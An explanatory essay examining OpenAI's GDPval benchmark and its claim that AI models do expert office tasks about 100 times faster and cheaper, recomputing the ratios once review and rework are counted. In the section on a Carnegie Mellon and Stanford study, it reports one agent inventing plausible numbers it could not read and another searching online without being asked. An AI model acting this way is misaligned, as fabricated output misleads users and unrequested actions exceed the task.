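# OpenAI's claim that AI models do expert tasks about 100 times faster and cheaper

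## What GDPval tested and what OpenAI claimed

GDPval tests how well AI models do office work. OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT, published it on September 25, 2025, and named it after gross domestic product because its tasks come from the industries that contribute most to American GDP. A model receives an assignment like one a lawyer, nurse or sales manager might get, and produces the required spreadsheet, report or slide deck. A professional from the same occupation then compares the result with a human expert's.

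OpenAI's announcement, *Measuring the performance of our models on real-world tasks* (2025), is mostly about the quality of the work. In one sentence, OpenAI claims that frontier models (the most capable at the time) can complete GDPval tasks "roughly 100x faster and 100x cheaper than industry experts." It heavily qualifies this in the next sentence. The figures reflect "pure model inference time and API billing rates" (how long the model runs, and what its maker charges for the run), and they leave out human oversight, repeated attempts and the work needed to put the output to use. OpenAI then makes a much smaller claim, that it expects people would save time and money by giving a task to a model before trying it with a human, especially on tasks where models are strong.

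So the hundredfold figure matters for actual work only to the extent that the omitted steps are quick and inexpensive. Their time and cost depend on what the tasks were and how good the output was.

### Choosing the work

In *GDPval*, the paper behind the announcement, Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025) started with the nine sectors that each contribute more than 5% of US GDP. From each sector they chose the five mostly digital occupations with the largest total wages, except that retail trade supplied only four, for a total of 44. They had GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, classify the tasks listed for each occupation in the US Labor Department's O\*NET database as digital or not. An occupation qualified if at least 60% of its tasks were classified as digital, weighted by relevance, importance and frequency.

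The "digital" label is generous. In the version of the paper they later presented at ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference, Patwardhan and colleagues give registered nurses a digital score of 81% and concierges 71%. GPT-4o counted explaining fees and answering the telephone as digital work for rental-counter clerks. GDPval tests only work that a person can do at a computer. People in the 44 occupations earn about $3 trillion a year in total, but they earn a good part of it working face to face with customers and patients.

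Practitioners wrote the tasks. They needed at least four years in the occupation and averaged 14, and they had to pass a video interview, a background check and a quiz. OpenAI accepted roughly one applicant in ten and paid at least $40 an hour. Each writer used work from their own career to create a request, usually with reference files attached, and a deliverable, the finished product requested. Other experts reviewed every task at least three times. OpenAI also used its models to screen the submissions and flag, for example, tasks that appeared to take only five minutes.

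This produced 30 tasks per occupation, or 1,320 in all. OpenAI released five per occupation to the public, and its published results on quality, speed and cost come from these 220 tasks, called the "gold subset." The experts estimated that the median task in the subset takes five hours, the shortest half an hour and the longest 100 hours.

Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues' conference poster for *GDPval* (2026) prints one task in full. The task is for a concierge at a private golf club in Hawaii to write a standard operating procedure, as a PDF, for "hale club" reservations. The hale club is a secondary membership that lets new or prospective members live on the property while they buy or build a home there. The concierge team handles these reservations and will use the PDF as its official reference, so it has to set out every step and system involved, include screenshots, carry professional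 branding and work both in print and on a screen. Two Word files come with the request, one with detailed instructions for making a reservation and the other with the screenshots. A human expert made one PDF, GPT-5 made another, and a grader had to say which was better.

The task is believable, the kind of work that people put off for a month. The request includes the screenshots and a written procedure that somebody has already worked out, so the remaining work is to organize the material and lay it out well.

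### Grading the results

Graders came from the same occupation as the task. They saw the request, the reference files and two or more unlabeled deliverables, then ranked the deliverables and explained their rankings in writing. Each verdict on a model's deliverable was a win (better than the expert's), a tie (as good) or a loss. Each model attempted every task three times and three graders judged each attempt, so each model had nine comparisons per task and 1,980 in total.

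A comparison took over an hour on average. This is relevant to the hundredfold claim because a professional who receives a model's work has to review it in a similar way before relying on it.

Agreement between graders averaged 71%. Patwardhan and colleagues score a pair of graders 1 if they reach the same verdict, one half if only one of them calls a tie, and 0 if they reach opposite verdicts. Two graders tossing coins would average 50%. Agreement was highest for the weakest models, whose output is easy to tell from an expert's, so it was presumably below average for the best models. When new experts re-graded comparisons that GPT-5 had lost, 23% of their ratings favored the model's version. A single verdict on one task is therefore very weak evidence. The averages over nearly two thousand comparisons are much steadier, though they rest on only 220 tasks.

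The blinding was also imperfect, because stylistic habits could identify the models. OpenAI's models often used em dashes, Claude often wrote in the first person, and Grok occasionally referred to itself by name. Appearance may have swayed graders as well. *OpenAI says top AI models are reaching expert territory on real-world knowledge work* (The Decoder, 2025) suggests that neat formatting and strong visuals can win points even when the content is no better. That would fit the results by file type, since Claude did best on every kind of deliverable except plain text, which has little layout and where GPT-5 led. The experts had an advantage too, because they had written the tasks themselves and knew exactly what each request was after, while the models had only the request and its files.

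At launch, Claude Opus 4.1, from OpenAI's competitor Anthropic, came first, winning or tying 47.6% of comparisons. GPT-5 followed at 38.8% and OpenAI's earlier o3 at 34.1% (Clark, 2025, *Import AI 429*). Few of GPT-5's successes were ties, as OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5.2* (2025) reports that it clearly won 35.5% of comparisons.

When OpenAI made the claim in September 2025, its own best model was losing to the expert in about six comparisons out of ten. The ratio of running times is the same whether the model wins or loses. Later models scored higher. The same December 2025 post put GPT-5.2 at 70.9% wins or ties, and the ICLR poster has a top model at roughly 74%.

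Results also varied widely by occupation. Gizmodo's *OpenAI says ChatGPT can already do some work tasks as well as humans* (2025) gave the extremes for Claude Opus 4.1, again counting wins and ties: 81% for counter and rental clerks, 17% for industrial engineers, and 2% for audio and video technicians. Each percentage comes from only five tasks, so the exact figures are unreliable. The gap between 81% and 2% is still hard to attribute to noise, and the average would have been no use to an employer of audio and video technicians.

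### What the test leaves out

In GDPval, the model gets the full context for a task in the prompt and makes one attempt, with no chance to revise its work after feedback. Patwardhan and colleagues excluded all physical labor, as well as work that depends on extensive unwritten knowledge, personal data, proprietary software or communication between people. GDPval also doesn't test whether a model can work out what task needs doing. OpenAI gives the example of a lawyer who may have to talk to the client before deciding that a legal brief is the right approach.

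There is some evidence that the prompts are realistic. Graders judged 89% of those in the gold subset well specified, meaning about as clear and detailed as they would expect at work, and only about 3% overspecified. However, they were rating finished prompts, so the ratings don't measure how long it takes to produce one.

In one experiment, Patwardhan and colleagues shortened the prompts to an average of 42% of their original length, measured in tokens, the word fragments that models process. They removed advice on how to approach the problem, detailed expectations about format, and hints about where to find particular data in the reference files. Human graders found that GPT-5 did worse with the shorter prompts, mainly because it struggled to figure out the missing context.

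The finding covers only one model, and the researchers tested it on an earlier version of the gold subset, so the win rates are not directly comparable with the 38.8% above. They also report no trial in which professionals worked from the same shortened prompts, so it is unclear how much of the drop is specific to models. People do badly with vague instructions too, although they can ask for clarification. Still, it is clear enough that part of GPT-5's performance came from the work of the person who wrote the longer prompt. The hundredfold figure does not include the time that person spent.

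Better instructions also improve performance. When the researchers told GPT-5 to convert its files to images and check them for formatting errors before submitting, its win rate rose by five percentage points.

### Where the figure appears, and where it does not

OpenAI's announcement and paper make quite different claims about speed and cost. The announcement gives the round figure of 100, which is for a model running alone. The paper's abstract gives no multiple, and its claim is about a person and a model working together. It describes "the potential for frontier models, when paired with human oversight," to do the tasks faster and cheaper than unaided experts.

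The paper's appendix gives the actual ratios. For GPT-5, the "naive ratio," which compares expert time with model running time, is 90 for speed and 474 for cost. The ratios that count review and rework are between 1.1 and 1.7. Patwardhan and colleagues included the whole table in the paper on launch day. When Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2026) published the work at ICLR, they kept the table and the cautious abstract, and added an ethics statement warning that people could misuse the results "to make premature claims about job replacement."

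OpenAI's own wording changed in the same direction. In its December post, OpenAI said GPT-5.2 worked at more than 11 times the speed of professionals and less than 1% of the cost, and this time mentioned human oversight in the same sentence.

By then, others had already repeated the first version. Axios' *Bots are elbowing out humans in skill at office work*, published on launch day, gave the hundredfold figure and immediately explained, under the heading "Yes, but," that the numbers are based on model running time and billing rates and omit the human contribution that a real workplace requires. Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic who writes a widely read newsletter, called the speed and cost result more significant than the win rates and quoted OpenAI's sentence without the caveat that followed it.

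Marketing AI Institute, an education company for marketers, went further in *OpenAI's New Benchmark Shows AI Does Knowledge Work 100X Faster and Cheaper Than Experts*. The headline generalizes from 220 self-contained tasks to "knowledge work", and the article never mentions oversight, iteration or integration. OpenAI's smaller claim was that it expected savings from giving a task to a model before trying it with a human, which allows for the model failing and the human doing the task anyway. The article changes this to savings from giving some of the tasks to a model instead of a human.

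## How the 100-fold ratio was computed

Patwardhan and colleagues computed the naive ratio behind the hundredfold figure by dividing the average time an expert needs for a task by the average time a model needs to produce a deliverable. They did the same with cost.

Experts took an average of 404 minutes (about 6.7 hours) per task in the gold subset, at an average cost of $361. The experts reported their own times. The researchers calculated the cost by multiplying the hours by the occupation's median hourly wage from the US Bureau of Labor Statistics. For the models, they ran each task three times through OpenAI's API, the paid interface that software developers use, and averaged the recorded response times and the invoiced fees.

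The paper reports the ratios for four OpenAI models. Dividing the expert averages by these ratios gives the models' times and fees, shown in the last two columns here.

| Model | Win rate | Speed ratio | Cost ratio | Time per task | Fee per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 12.5% | 327 | 5,172 | 1.2 min | $0.07 |
| o4-mini | 29.1% | 186 | 1,265 | 2.2 min | $0.29 |
| o3 | 35.2% | 161 | 480 | 2.5 min | $0.75 |
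| GPT-5 | 39.0% | 90 | 474 | 4.5 min | $0.76 |

The win rates seem to include ties, although Patwardhan and colleagues define them as the share of deliverables that graders rated better than the expert's. GPT-5's win rate of 39.0% is close to its published 38.8% for wins and ties combined, and well above its 35.5% for clear wins.

GPT-5 took about four and a half minutes and cost 76 cents per task. "Roughly 100x" is a fair rounding of its speed ratio, but its cost ratio was almost five times that.

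OpenAI applied the figure to "frontier models" in its announcement, but the calculation covers only OpenAI's own models. It leaves out Claude Opus 4.1, which produced the best work. In the conference version of the paper, Patwardhan and colleagues explain that they ran Claude through its web interface, which handled files more reliably than its API but does not report times or token counts. Gemini and Grok had similar problems with files. The researchers used GPT models "as a stand-in for frontier models generally."

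### The weakest model has the best ratio

GPT-4o has the best ratio for both speed and cost, but it lost to the expert about seven times out of eight. It was fast partly because it produced very little output. Artificial Analysis, an independent tester of AI models, has rerun the GDPval tasks with its own software. Its *GDPval-AA v2.1 Benchmark* reports that a late-2024 version of GPT-4o produced 268,000 tokens over the whole test, the fewest of any model. That is about 1,200 tokens per task, or less than a thousand words, for work that typically takes an expert five hours.

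Nothing in the formula prevents this. A program that returned a blank page after one second would be 24,000 times faster than the experts.

The ratio could be corrected by dividing the time and cost of each run by the share of runs that succeed. If 39% of GPT-5's runs are good enough, each success takes about 11.5 minutes of running time and $1.95 in fees. For GPT-4o, a success takes about 10 minutes and 56 cents. GPT-4o is still faster and cheaper by this measure because its runs are so quick and cheap that seven failures per success hardly matter, as long as nobody has to read eight deliverables to find the good one.

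### How far to trust the inputs

The expert times are the least certain input to the speed ratio because they are estimates, whereas the model times were logged by computer. Experts reported how long each task takes in the real world when they submitted it, and reviewers from the same occupation corrected the errors they found. Patwardhan and colleagues acknowledge that the experts could have guessed too high or too low. Brand and Burnham (2026), in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, a review for the research group Epoch AI, describe the times as coming from experts who completed the tasks, but the times are self-reported, according to a footnote in Patwardhan and colleagues' paper.

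The estimates may be too high. The tasks come from the writers' past work, and in the original job somebody had to find the right files and work out what the client wanted. A writer who remembers the whole job may count hours of work that the model doesn't have to do, because the GDPval prompt already supplies the results. Still, self-reported hours can be informative. The Remote Labor Index, a test built from real freelance projects, also relies on them, and Brand and Burnham note that the hours correlate well with what the freelancers earned.

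The ratios also depend on which average is used for the experts' time and cost. The speed ratio of 90 uses 6.7 hours, but a table of task characteristics elsewhere in the GDPval paper lists a mean of 9.49 hours and a median of 5 hours for the same 220 tasks. With GPT-5's running time unchanged, that mean would raise the speed ratio to 127, and the median would lower it to 67. For cost, the table's mean of $398 gives a ratio of 523, and its median of $175 gives 230. The ratios from medians are rough because they compare a median for the experts with a mean for the model.

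It is unclear why the two means differ. The implied hourly wage is $54 in the ratio and $42 in the table, so one mean is not a scaled-up version of the other. The calculations must weight occupations differently or use different estimates for some tasks.

A few long tasks have a large effect on the mean. A quarter of the tasks take less than 2.4 hours, while the single 100-hour task adds 27 minutes to the average over 220 tasks. The models' win rates were highest for tasks of under two hours and fell steadily as tasks got longer, so the tasks that raise the ratio most are the ones where the model's output was least likely to be good enough.

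The wage figures probably err in the other direction, by understating what experts cost. Patwardhan and colleagues point out that they recruited highly experienced people, who would cost more than the median for their occupation. Wages also leave out benefits, payroll taxes and office space, and a client who hires a law firm pays the firm's rate rather than the lawyer's wage. If an expert actually cost twice the wage, GPT-5's cost ratio would be about 950.

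OpenAI sets the model's fee, which may be more or less than the service costs to supply. The price can also change while the model stays the same. OpenAI's *Advancing the price-performance frontier with GPT‑5.6* (2026) announced an 80% price cut for the small model GPT-5.6 Luna, which multiplied Luna's cost ratio by five with no improvement in its work. OpenAI attributes the cut to more efficient operation, so in this case the price did follow the cost. Customers can also pay for speed. OpenAI's launch page for a newer model, *GPT-6 Astra*, offers a fast mode with up to twice the speed at twice the price, which could double the speed ratio but would halve the cost ratio.

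GPT-5 produced deliverables much faster and more cheaply than professionals on any reasonable choice of inputs. Even if the experts took half as long as they reported and the model's fee were twice as high, GPT-5 would need only about 2% of the expert's time and less than 1% of the cost.

### Better models took longer

The speed ratio fell within three months from 90 for GPT-5 to the "more than 11" that OpenAI gave for GPT-5.2. If the expert averages stayed the same, a GPT-5.2 run could have taken up to 37 minutes and cost up to $3.61, just under 1% of the expert's cost. These are only upper limits, since OpenAI didn't publish the inputs. It said the estimates were "based on historical metrics" but didn't say which ones.

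The share of wins and ties nearly doubled even as the ratio fell by as much as seven eighths, so the model with the lower ratio was much more useful.

A reasoning model writes out intermediate steps before it answers, one token at a time. On tasks like these it also works in turns, opening a file, running some code, looking at the result and revising. Every token takes time and costs money, so longer reasoning lowers both ratios. It also tends to improve the work. In the original GDPval experiments, Patwardhan and colleagues raised GPT-5's score by up to 6.1 percentage points, and o3's by up to 4.3, by increasing reasoning effort. OpenAI tested GPT-5.2 at the highest effort available in ChatGPT Pro, its most expensive individual subscription.

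Other ways of improving quality also raise the cost. Patwardhan and colleagues tried having GPT-5 produce four versions of a deliverable and pick the best. Paying for four runs and the judging would lower the cost ratio from 474 to below 120.

Independent measurements suggest that most of the time goes into writing tokens. In June 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026) published running times for AA-Briefcase, its test of office tasks set within long projects. GPT-5.5 took about 11 minutes per task at a high effort setting, and Claude Opus 4.8 took about 23. Claude Fable 5 took an estimated 28.5 minutes. It wrote about 139,000 tokens per task at 91 tokens per second, which takes roughly 25 minutes, and its tools ran for another three. Across the models tested, tools accounted for about 12% of the time.

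But newer models can be both faster and better. On OSWorld 2.0, a test of how well models operate a computer, OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 72.6% in about 40 minutes per task, while its predecessor GPT-5.6 Sol scored 65.7% in about 75 minutes.

In September 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026) found that Astra took 24 turns per GDPval task, against 45 for Sol and 60 for Claude Fable 5.1. But Astra also scored about 45 points lower than Sol on the Elo scale, a rating based on head-to-head comparisons. This is only one pair of models, so it doesn't prove that the shorter runs caused the lower score, but it is consistent with that explanation.

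### What models cost now

Fees per task have risen well above GPT-5's 76 cents, at least for the best models on demanding work. On Artificial Analysis' Intelligence Index, which combines tests in office work, coding and science, GPT-6 Astra cost an average of $0.82 to $3.26 per task, depending on reasoning effort, and Claude Fable 5.1 averaged $7.63. SemiAnalysis' *GDPx*, a benchmark of 206 tasks in fields such as chip design, law and finance, plots models on a scale from $1 to $50 per task. The best of them, Claude Opus 5.5, scores only 12%.

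Neither source gives the cost of a person doing the same tasks, so the ratio can't be computed directly. As a rough guide, dividing GDPval's human cost of $361 by fees of $3.26 and $7.63 would give cost ratios of 111 and 47. The advantage is still large, but quoting GPT-5's ratio of 474 for a current frontier model probably overstates it several times over.

OpenAI now mostly compares its models with one another. GDPval scores kept rising in 2026, and OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5.5* reports 84.9% wins and ties for GPT-5.5, but the results tables on the Astra launch page omit GDPval. On that page, OpenAI promises that Astra can do many time-consuming chores "faster than you can," but doesn't say how much faster. In a later post for businesses, *GPT‑6 Astra*, OpenAI promises "more useful work per dollar" and a lower cost per task, again without a ratio to human experts. In OpenAI's customer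 story *Basis completes a tax workbook 2x faster with GPT-6 Astra*, the speedup is relative to GPT-5.6 Sol, not to an accountant.

OpenAI's *A scorecard for the AI age* (2026) advises finance chiefs to divide the full cost of the work, including employees' time, review, retries and rework, by the number of tasks that meet the required standard. By this measure, the naive ratio counts only a small part of the cost of using a model.

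### A direct comparison with accountants

*Human Baselines for Benchmarks* (Barton, 2026), published by Mercor in October 2026, avoids some of these problems because people and models attempted the same tasks and were scored on the same criteria. Mercor has a commercial interest in this kind of testing because it sells evaluation work and expert-made data to AI companies. In the study, 12 licensed accountants with an average of about five and a half years' experience worked without AI on four scenarios about closing a company's books at the end of the month. Each scenario required them to search the company's files for the right numbers, do the calculations and deliver a table of results.

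Most of the accountants' attempts took between 30 and 180 minutes, and their average score was about 37%. Claude Opus 5 finished each of its 20 attempts in under 10 minutes and got everything right. It was therefore at least 3 times faster than most of the accountants' attempts, and at least 18 times faster than those that took 180 minutes. GPT-4o, which did best on OpenAI's naive ratios, scored close to zero on the same tasks.

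Mercor's cost figures are inconsistent. The page's summary describes AI as "10x cheaper," but its chart gives $0.21 for each scoring criterion that Claude met and $10.35 for each that the accountants met, a ratio of 49. The chart is more specific, and it accounts for quality by giving the cost per criterion met. However, it uses the median US accountant's wage, so it shares one weakness with OpenAI's calculation.

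Much of that gap comes from the accountants' mistakes. If they had met every criterion in the same time, their cost per criterion would have been roughly 37% of what it was, and the ratio would have been about 18.

The tasks were unusual, which affects how much weight those mistakes deserve. They are simplified versions of problems Mercor designed to stump AI models, with realistic but hard-to-spot requirements that build on each other, so overlooking one number could ruin the score. The task writers expected a junior accountant to score only 30% and a mid-level one 55%. The accountants also had no colleagues to ask and no prior knowledge of the company. Barton notes that the tasks tested what models do best, such as searching files and following detailed instructions, and left out work like talking to clients.

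Barton originally designed the study to measure how much AI helps accountants. The models scored perfectly on their own, so an improvement could not be measured, and the published study instead compares Claude alone with accountants alone.

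## What is left after review and rework

The naive ratio leaves out the work of checking a deliverable and redoing it if it falls short. The accounting study leaves it out too, since nobody in it had to rely on Claude's tables. Patwardhan and colleagues estimate the time and cost of these steps in their appendix, and counting them removes most of the hundredfold advantage.

OpenAI estimated review time using software that recorded how long each expert took the first time they graded a given task. The average was 109 minutes, or $86 at median wages. GPT-5 took about four and a half minutes to produce a deliverable, so human review took roughly 24 times as long.

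Grading differs somewhat from checking a draft before sending it to a client. Graders needed extra time to rank the deliverables and explain the ranking, but they also had an expert's version to compare against, and nobody would blame them for a mistake they missed. So it is hard to say whether 109 minutes is too high or too low for ordinary review.

### The two formulas

Let H be the time an expert needs for the task, M the model's running time, R the review time, and w the win rate, here the share of the model's deliverables that are good enough to use. In the simpler scenario, a professional runs the model once, reviews the result, and does the whole task by hand if the result falls short. The expected time is

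M + R + (1 − w)H

For GPT-5 this is 4.5 + 109 + 0.61 × 404, or about 360 minutes, compared with 404 minutes without the model. Dividing 404 by 360 gives a try-once ratio of 1.12. The same sum for cost is $0.76 + $86 + 0.61 × $361, or $307, which gives a ratio of 1.18.

In the other scenario, the professional reruns the model after every failure and reviews each new draft. Each attempt costs M + R, and it takes 1/w attempts on average to get a success, so the expected time is

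(M + R)/w

GPT-5 needs 2.6 attempts on average, which take 291 minutes and cost $222. The try-repeatedly ratios are therefore 1.39 for speed and 1.63 for cost (1.62 from the rounded inputs). Patwardhan and colleagues describe this method as trying n times before doing the task by hand, but their published figures are for unlimited attempts. If the professional gives up on the model after two attempts, the same inputs give 1.21 for speed and 1.32 for cost.

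Trying the model once saves 44 minutes on a job of nearly seven hours. Neither formula includes the time to write the request, so a prompt that takes 45 minutes to write would eliminate the saving, unless a client or manager had already written the instructions.

GPT-4o, the model with the best naive ratios, makes its users slower. Its try-once speed ratio is 0.87 and its try-repeatedly speed ratio is 0.46. Someone who kept trying until GPT-4o produced a good deliverable would review eight drafts on average and spend almost 15 hours on a task that takes under seven by hand.

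A cost ratio of 1.63 means that the new cost is 1/1.63, or 61%, of the old one, so the work is 39% cheaper. In September 2025, the business professor Ethan Mollick overstated this saving in One Useful Thing's *Real AI Agents and Real Work*, where he wrote that experts who delegate first and check the results would work "forty percent faster and sixty percent cheaper." "Forty percent faster" is correct if it means more tasks per hour, but the time per task falls by only 28%. Mollick also described experts making a couple of attempts with AI and then doing the work themselves. With two attempts, the saving is about 18% of the time and 24% of the cost.

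### Break-even and ceiling

Two further results follow from OpenAI's inputs, although the paper doesn't state them. The first is how good a model has to be before using it saves any time. Setting either formula below H gives the same condition:

w > (M + R)/H

For GPT-5, this threshold is about 28% for time and 24% for cost. GPT-5 exceeds both with a win rate of 39%. The small model o4-mini only just exceeds its threshold for time, with a win rate of 29.1% and a try-once speed ratio of 1.02.

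Review time also limits the savings. Even if a model were instant and never failed, so that M was zero and w was 100%, the professional would still spend 109 minutes on review, and the speedup would be 404/109, or 3.7. The limit for cost is 4.2. No improvement in the model can beat these figures while people review every deliverable and take as long over it as the graders did. Faster models barely help, since making GPT-5 instant would raise its try-once ratio only from 1.12 to 1.14.

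Going beyond 3.7 therefore requires cheaper review. Patwardhan and colleagues tried to provide this by training a model to grade deliverables. It agreed with human experts 66% of the time, not far below the 71% agreement between experts. However, the grader is built on GPT-5 and agreed less well with people about the output of strong OpenAI models, which is what a GPT-5 user would need it to grade. The researchers also excluded 12 of the 220 tasks because it could not grade them reliably, and they still recommend human graders.

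*Management as AI superpower*, Mollick's 2026 article in One Useful Thing, compares the time needed to do a task with the time needed to request, wait for and check the AI's version. If a task takes an hour and checking takes half an hour, delegating is worthwhile only when the model is very likely to succeed, although the formula puts the threshold at just over 50%. For a ten-hour task, it may be worth spending several hours working with the model.

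Mollick then applies this to GPT-5.2, assuming a seven-hour task, a 72% chance of success and an hour of evaluation, and concludes that trying the model first would save three hours on average. Those inputs give about three hours spent and four saved. Mollick also mentions prompting time but doesn't estimate it, and an hour of prompting would reduce the saving to about three hours. Alternatively, using the measured review time of 109 minutes instead of 60 would reduce the saving to 3.2 hours.

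### Why the ratios may be too low

Both formulas discard every draft that loses to the expert's, even though some of those drafts are usable. Patwardhan and colleagues had other experts rate how badly a set of GPT-5's losing deliverables had failed. The most common rating was "acceptable but subpar", meaning usable but weaker than the human version. About 29% of the ratings were "bad" or "catastrophic" and 23% favored the model's version, which leaves roughly 48% for "acceptable but subpar".

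An employer satisfied with acceptable work would therefore redo much less of it. Counting acceptable drafts as successes raises GPT-5's win rate from 39% to about 68%, its try-once speed ratio to 1.7 and its try-repeatedly ratio to 2.4. But the employer would get worse work than the expert's, and the ratios don't account for that difference in quality.

The try-repeatedly formula also leaves out what people learn between attempts. Patwardhan and colleagues point out that a professional would change the prompt to fix the errors in the last draft and would review the next one faster.

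The formulas also leave out review of the human expert's work, though supervisors and clients commonly check it. If every human deliverable also needed 109 minutes of review, including the ones redone after a model failed, GPT-5's ratios would rise to 1.20 and 1.76. The calculation also ignores the possibility that the expert's version could be unusable too.

### Why they may be too high

Models fail more often on long tasks, which also take the longest to redo. Patwardhan and colleagues define the expected time separately for each task, but they estimate the ratio by putting the average win rate and the average H into the formula, which doesn't account for the link between failure and task length.

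In an invented example, one task takes an hour and the model succeeds 80% of the time, while another takes nine hours and the model succeeds 20% of the time. The average win rate is 50% and the average length is five hours, so multiplying the averages gives 2.5 hours of rework per task. The true figure is 3.7 hours, because nearly all the rework comes from the nine-hour task. A similar error occurs if the model can retry until it succeeds. The average win rate implies two drafts per task, but the expected number is five for the nine-hour task and 1.25 for the one-hour task, an average of 3.1.

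Even this assumes that each rerun is independent and has the same chance of success. A model that can't read a particular drawing will probably fail to read it the second time too. At Claude Opus 4.1's win rate of 2% for audio and video technicians, a professional would spend about 90 hours reviewing an average of 50 drafts to get one good one. A sensible professional would stop long before that, but the reviews already done would still add to the cost.

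Reviewers also make mistakes, and each rerun of the model gives them another chance to accept a bad draft. Suppose a reviewer accepts every good draft and one in ten bad ones. With GPT-5, 6% of tasks would end with a bad deliverable if the model had a single attempt, and about 14% if it had unlimited attempts.

The paper's win rates seem to count ties as successes, but this choice matters less. Counting only GPT-5's clear wins (35.5%) would lower the speed ratios to 1.08 and 1.26. Counting ties seems better, though, since a deliverable as good as an expert's doesn't need redoing.

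It is unclear whether the errors in the two directions cancel out. The largest adjustment comes from accepting subpar work, and whether that is reasonable depends on the job.

### The price of a serious error

Skipping review would keep the whole naive advantage, and the severity ratings give a rough idea of when that would be too risky. Experts rated about 3% of GPT-5's failures as catastrophic, meaning harmful or dangerously wrong if used in real life. Patwardhan and colleagues give the examples of insulting a customer, making the wrong diagnosis and recommending fraud. Since GPT-5 failed on 61% of attempts, about 1.8% of all attempts, or one in 55, were catastrophic failures.

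Using GPT-5's output without review saves about $360 per task. That is roughly $20,000 over 55 tasks, one of which results in a catastrophic error. Unreviewed use therefore loses money if such errors cause more than about $20,000 of damage on average. If people also have to redo the deliverables that are bad but not catastrophic, about 16% of the total, that threshold falls to around $17,000.

A rude email to a customer will usually cost less than this threshold, but a wrong diagnosis can easily cost far more. The threshold is also only as reliable as the 3% figure, which is a small share of ratings from graders who often disagree. There is no comparable figure for the human experts, who presumably make catastrophic mistakes too, and any such mistakes would raise the threshold. Patwardhan and colleagues acknowledge that their ratios leave out the cost of catastrophic errors.

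### Newer models

GPT-5.2 is slower than GPT-5, but its much higher rate of wins or ties, 70.9%, more than makes up for the extra time. With GPT-5.2's maximum running time of 37 minutes, and H and R from the original paper, the expected time for one try is 37 + 109 + 0.291 × 404, or 263 minutes. This raises the try-once ratio from 1.12 to 1.53.

GPT-5.5, from April 2026, appears to be the newest model with a published win rate against human experts. OpenAI reports that it won or tied 84.9% of the time, compared with 83.0% for GPT-5.4, 80.3% for Claude Opus 4.7 and 67.3% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. OpenAI's *GPT‑5.6* (2026), which covers the next generation, gives only Elo scores on Artificial Analysis' version of GDPval, not win rates against people. Newer win rates may exist, since OpenAI's *The demand for frontier intelligence* (December 2026) links larger GDPval gains to faster growth in the use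 of frontier models.

The first four rows of the table are the paper's own figures. The last two are calculations that reuse the paper's H and R. The GPT-5.5 row also uses GPT-5.2's maximum running time and fee, because OpenAI gave no speed or cost ratio for GPT-5.5.

| Model | Win rate | Naive speed | Speed, one try | Speed, unlimited tries | Cost, one try | Cost, unlimited tries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
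| GPT-4o | 12.5% | 327 | 0.87 | 0.46 | 0.90 | 0.53 |
| o4-mini | 29.1% | 186 | 1.02 | 1.06 | 1.06 | 1.22 |
| o3 | 35.2% | 161 | 1.08 | 1.28 | 1.13 | 1.47 |
| GPT-5 | 39.0% | 90 | 1.12 | 1.39 | 1.18 | 1.63 |
| GPT-5.2 | 70.9% | 11 | 1.53 | 1.97 | 1.85 | 2.86 |
| GPT-5.5 | 84.9% | 11 (assumed) | 1.95 | 2.35 | 2.50 | 3.42 |

Every ratio improves down the table except the naive one, which gets worse. By these estimates, a professional who tries GPT-5.5 once before doing a task by hand needs about half the usual time. The borrowed running time makes little difference, because the try-once ratio would be 2.4 even if GPT-5.5 finished instantly.

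With GPT-5, most of the expected time was rework, at 246 minutes per task. With GPT-5.5, rework falls to 61 minutes, and review now takes the most time, at 109 minutes. The estimates therefore depend heavily on a review time measured with 2025 models. Review might be faster now because people trust the output more, or slower because the remaining mistakes are harder to find.

The result also depends more on ties than before. GPT-5.2 clearly won only 49.8% of comparisons, and if only clear wins counted, its try-once ratio would be 1.16. Even a successful deliverable may need some correction, and the formulas allow no time for that. OpenAI quotes a judge who thought one piece of GPT-5.2's work looked like the product of "a professional company with staff" but still found minor errors to correct in part of it.

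### Review and repair in observed work

All of these ratios combine separate measurements of experts, models and graders. *How Do AI Agents Do Human Work?* (Wang, Shao and colleagues, 2025) compared people and AI more directly, on 16 tasks in data analysis, engineering, computation, writing and design. The researchers, from Carnegie Mellon and Stanford, hired 48 freelancers, three for each task, and recorded their screens, keystrokes and mouse clicks. Four AI agents (models that can operate software and carry out many steps on their own) did the same tasks, and programs checked the results at several stages.

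On tasks that both people and agents completed successfully, the agents took 88.3% less time, or were about 8.5 times faster. The freelancers charged an average of $24.79 per task. The researchers could estimate costs for two of the agents, which came to $0.94 and $2.39 per task, or 96.2% and 90.4% less. But the agents' success rates were 32.5 to 49.5% lower than people's.

Some of the agents' failures would be hard to catch in a quick review. One agent could not read the figures in images of bills, which a person could do easily, so it invented plausible numbers and put them in a tidy spreadsheet. Another had trouble reading company reports that the user had supplied and searched online for other versions without being asked. To notice either problem, a reviewer would have to go back to the source files and do much of the task themselves.

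Wang and colleagues let the freelancers use whatever tools they liked, and about a quarter used AI. Those who used it for single steps, such as getting ideas for a logo, worked 24.3% faster than people who didn't use AI. Those who handed whole tasks to AI were 17.7% slower because they spent their time checking and debugging its output.

The slowdown fits the try-once formula with a low win rate, but it is weak evidence because it rests on so few people. A quarter of the 48 people is 12, and three quarters of those used AI only for single steps, which leaves about three who delegated whole tasks. Wang and colleagues also report that people who delegated whole tasks tended to have less expertise in them, so they might have been slow without AI too.

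GDPval's formulas don't cover the gain from delegating single steps. A person who delegates one step has less to review, and can catch a mistake before the rest of the work depends on it. In one trial, an agent failed a data-analysis task because it couldn't find the right files. When a person found the files first, the agent did the analysis correctly, and 68.7% faster than the person working alone.

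The formulas leave out another option, repairing a flawed draft. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, estimated in August 2025 how long such repairs would take in software. For METR's *Research Update*, an agent running Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempted 18 real tasks from two large open-source projects. Its code passed the project maintainers' tests 38% of the time. METR's staff then examined 15 submissions and found none that the projects could have accepted as they stood. All 15 had at least three kinds of problem, such as inadequate tests, missing documentation or poor formatting.

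METR estimated that fixing a submission would take 42 minutes on average, or 26 minutes if it had already passed the tests. The original maintainers had needed an average of 1.3 hours, or 78 minutes, to do the tasks. The repair times are very rough guesses by people who hadn't written the original code. The model tested is now old, and the two projects have unusually high standards.

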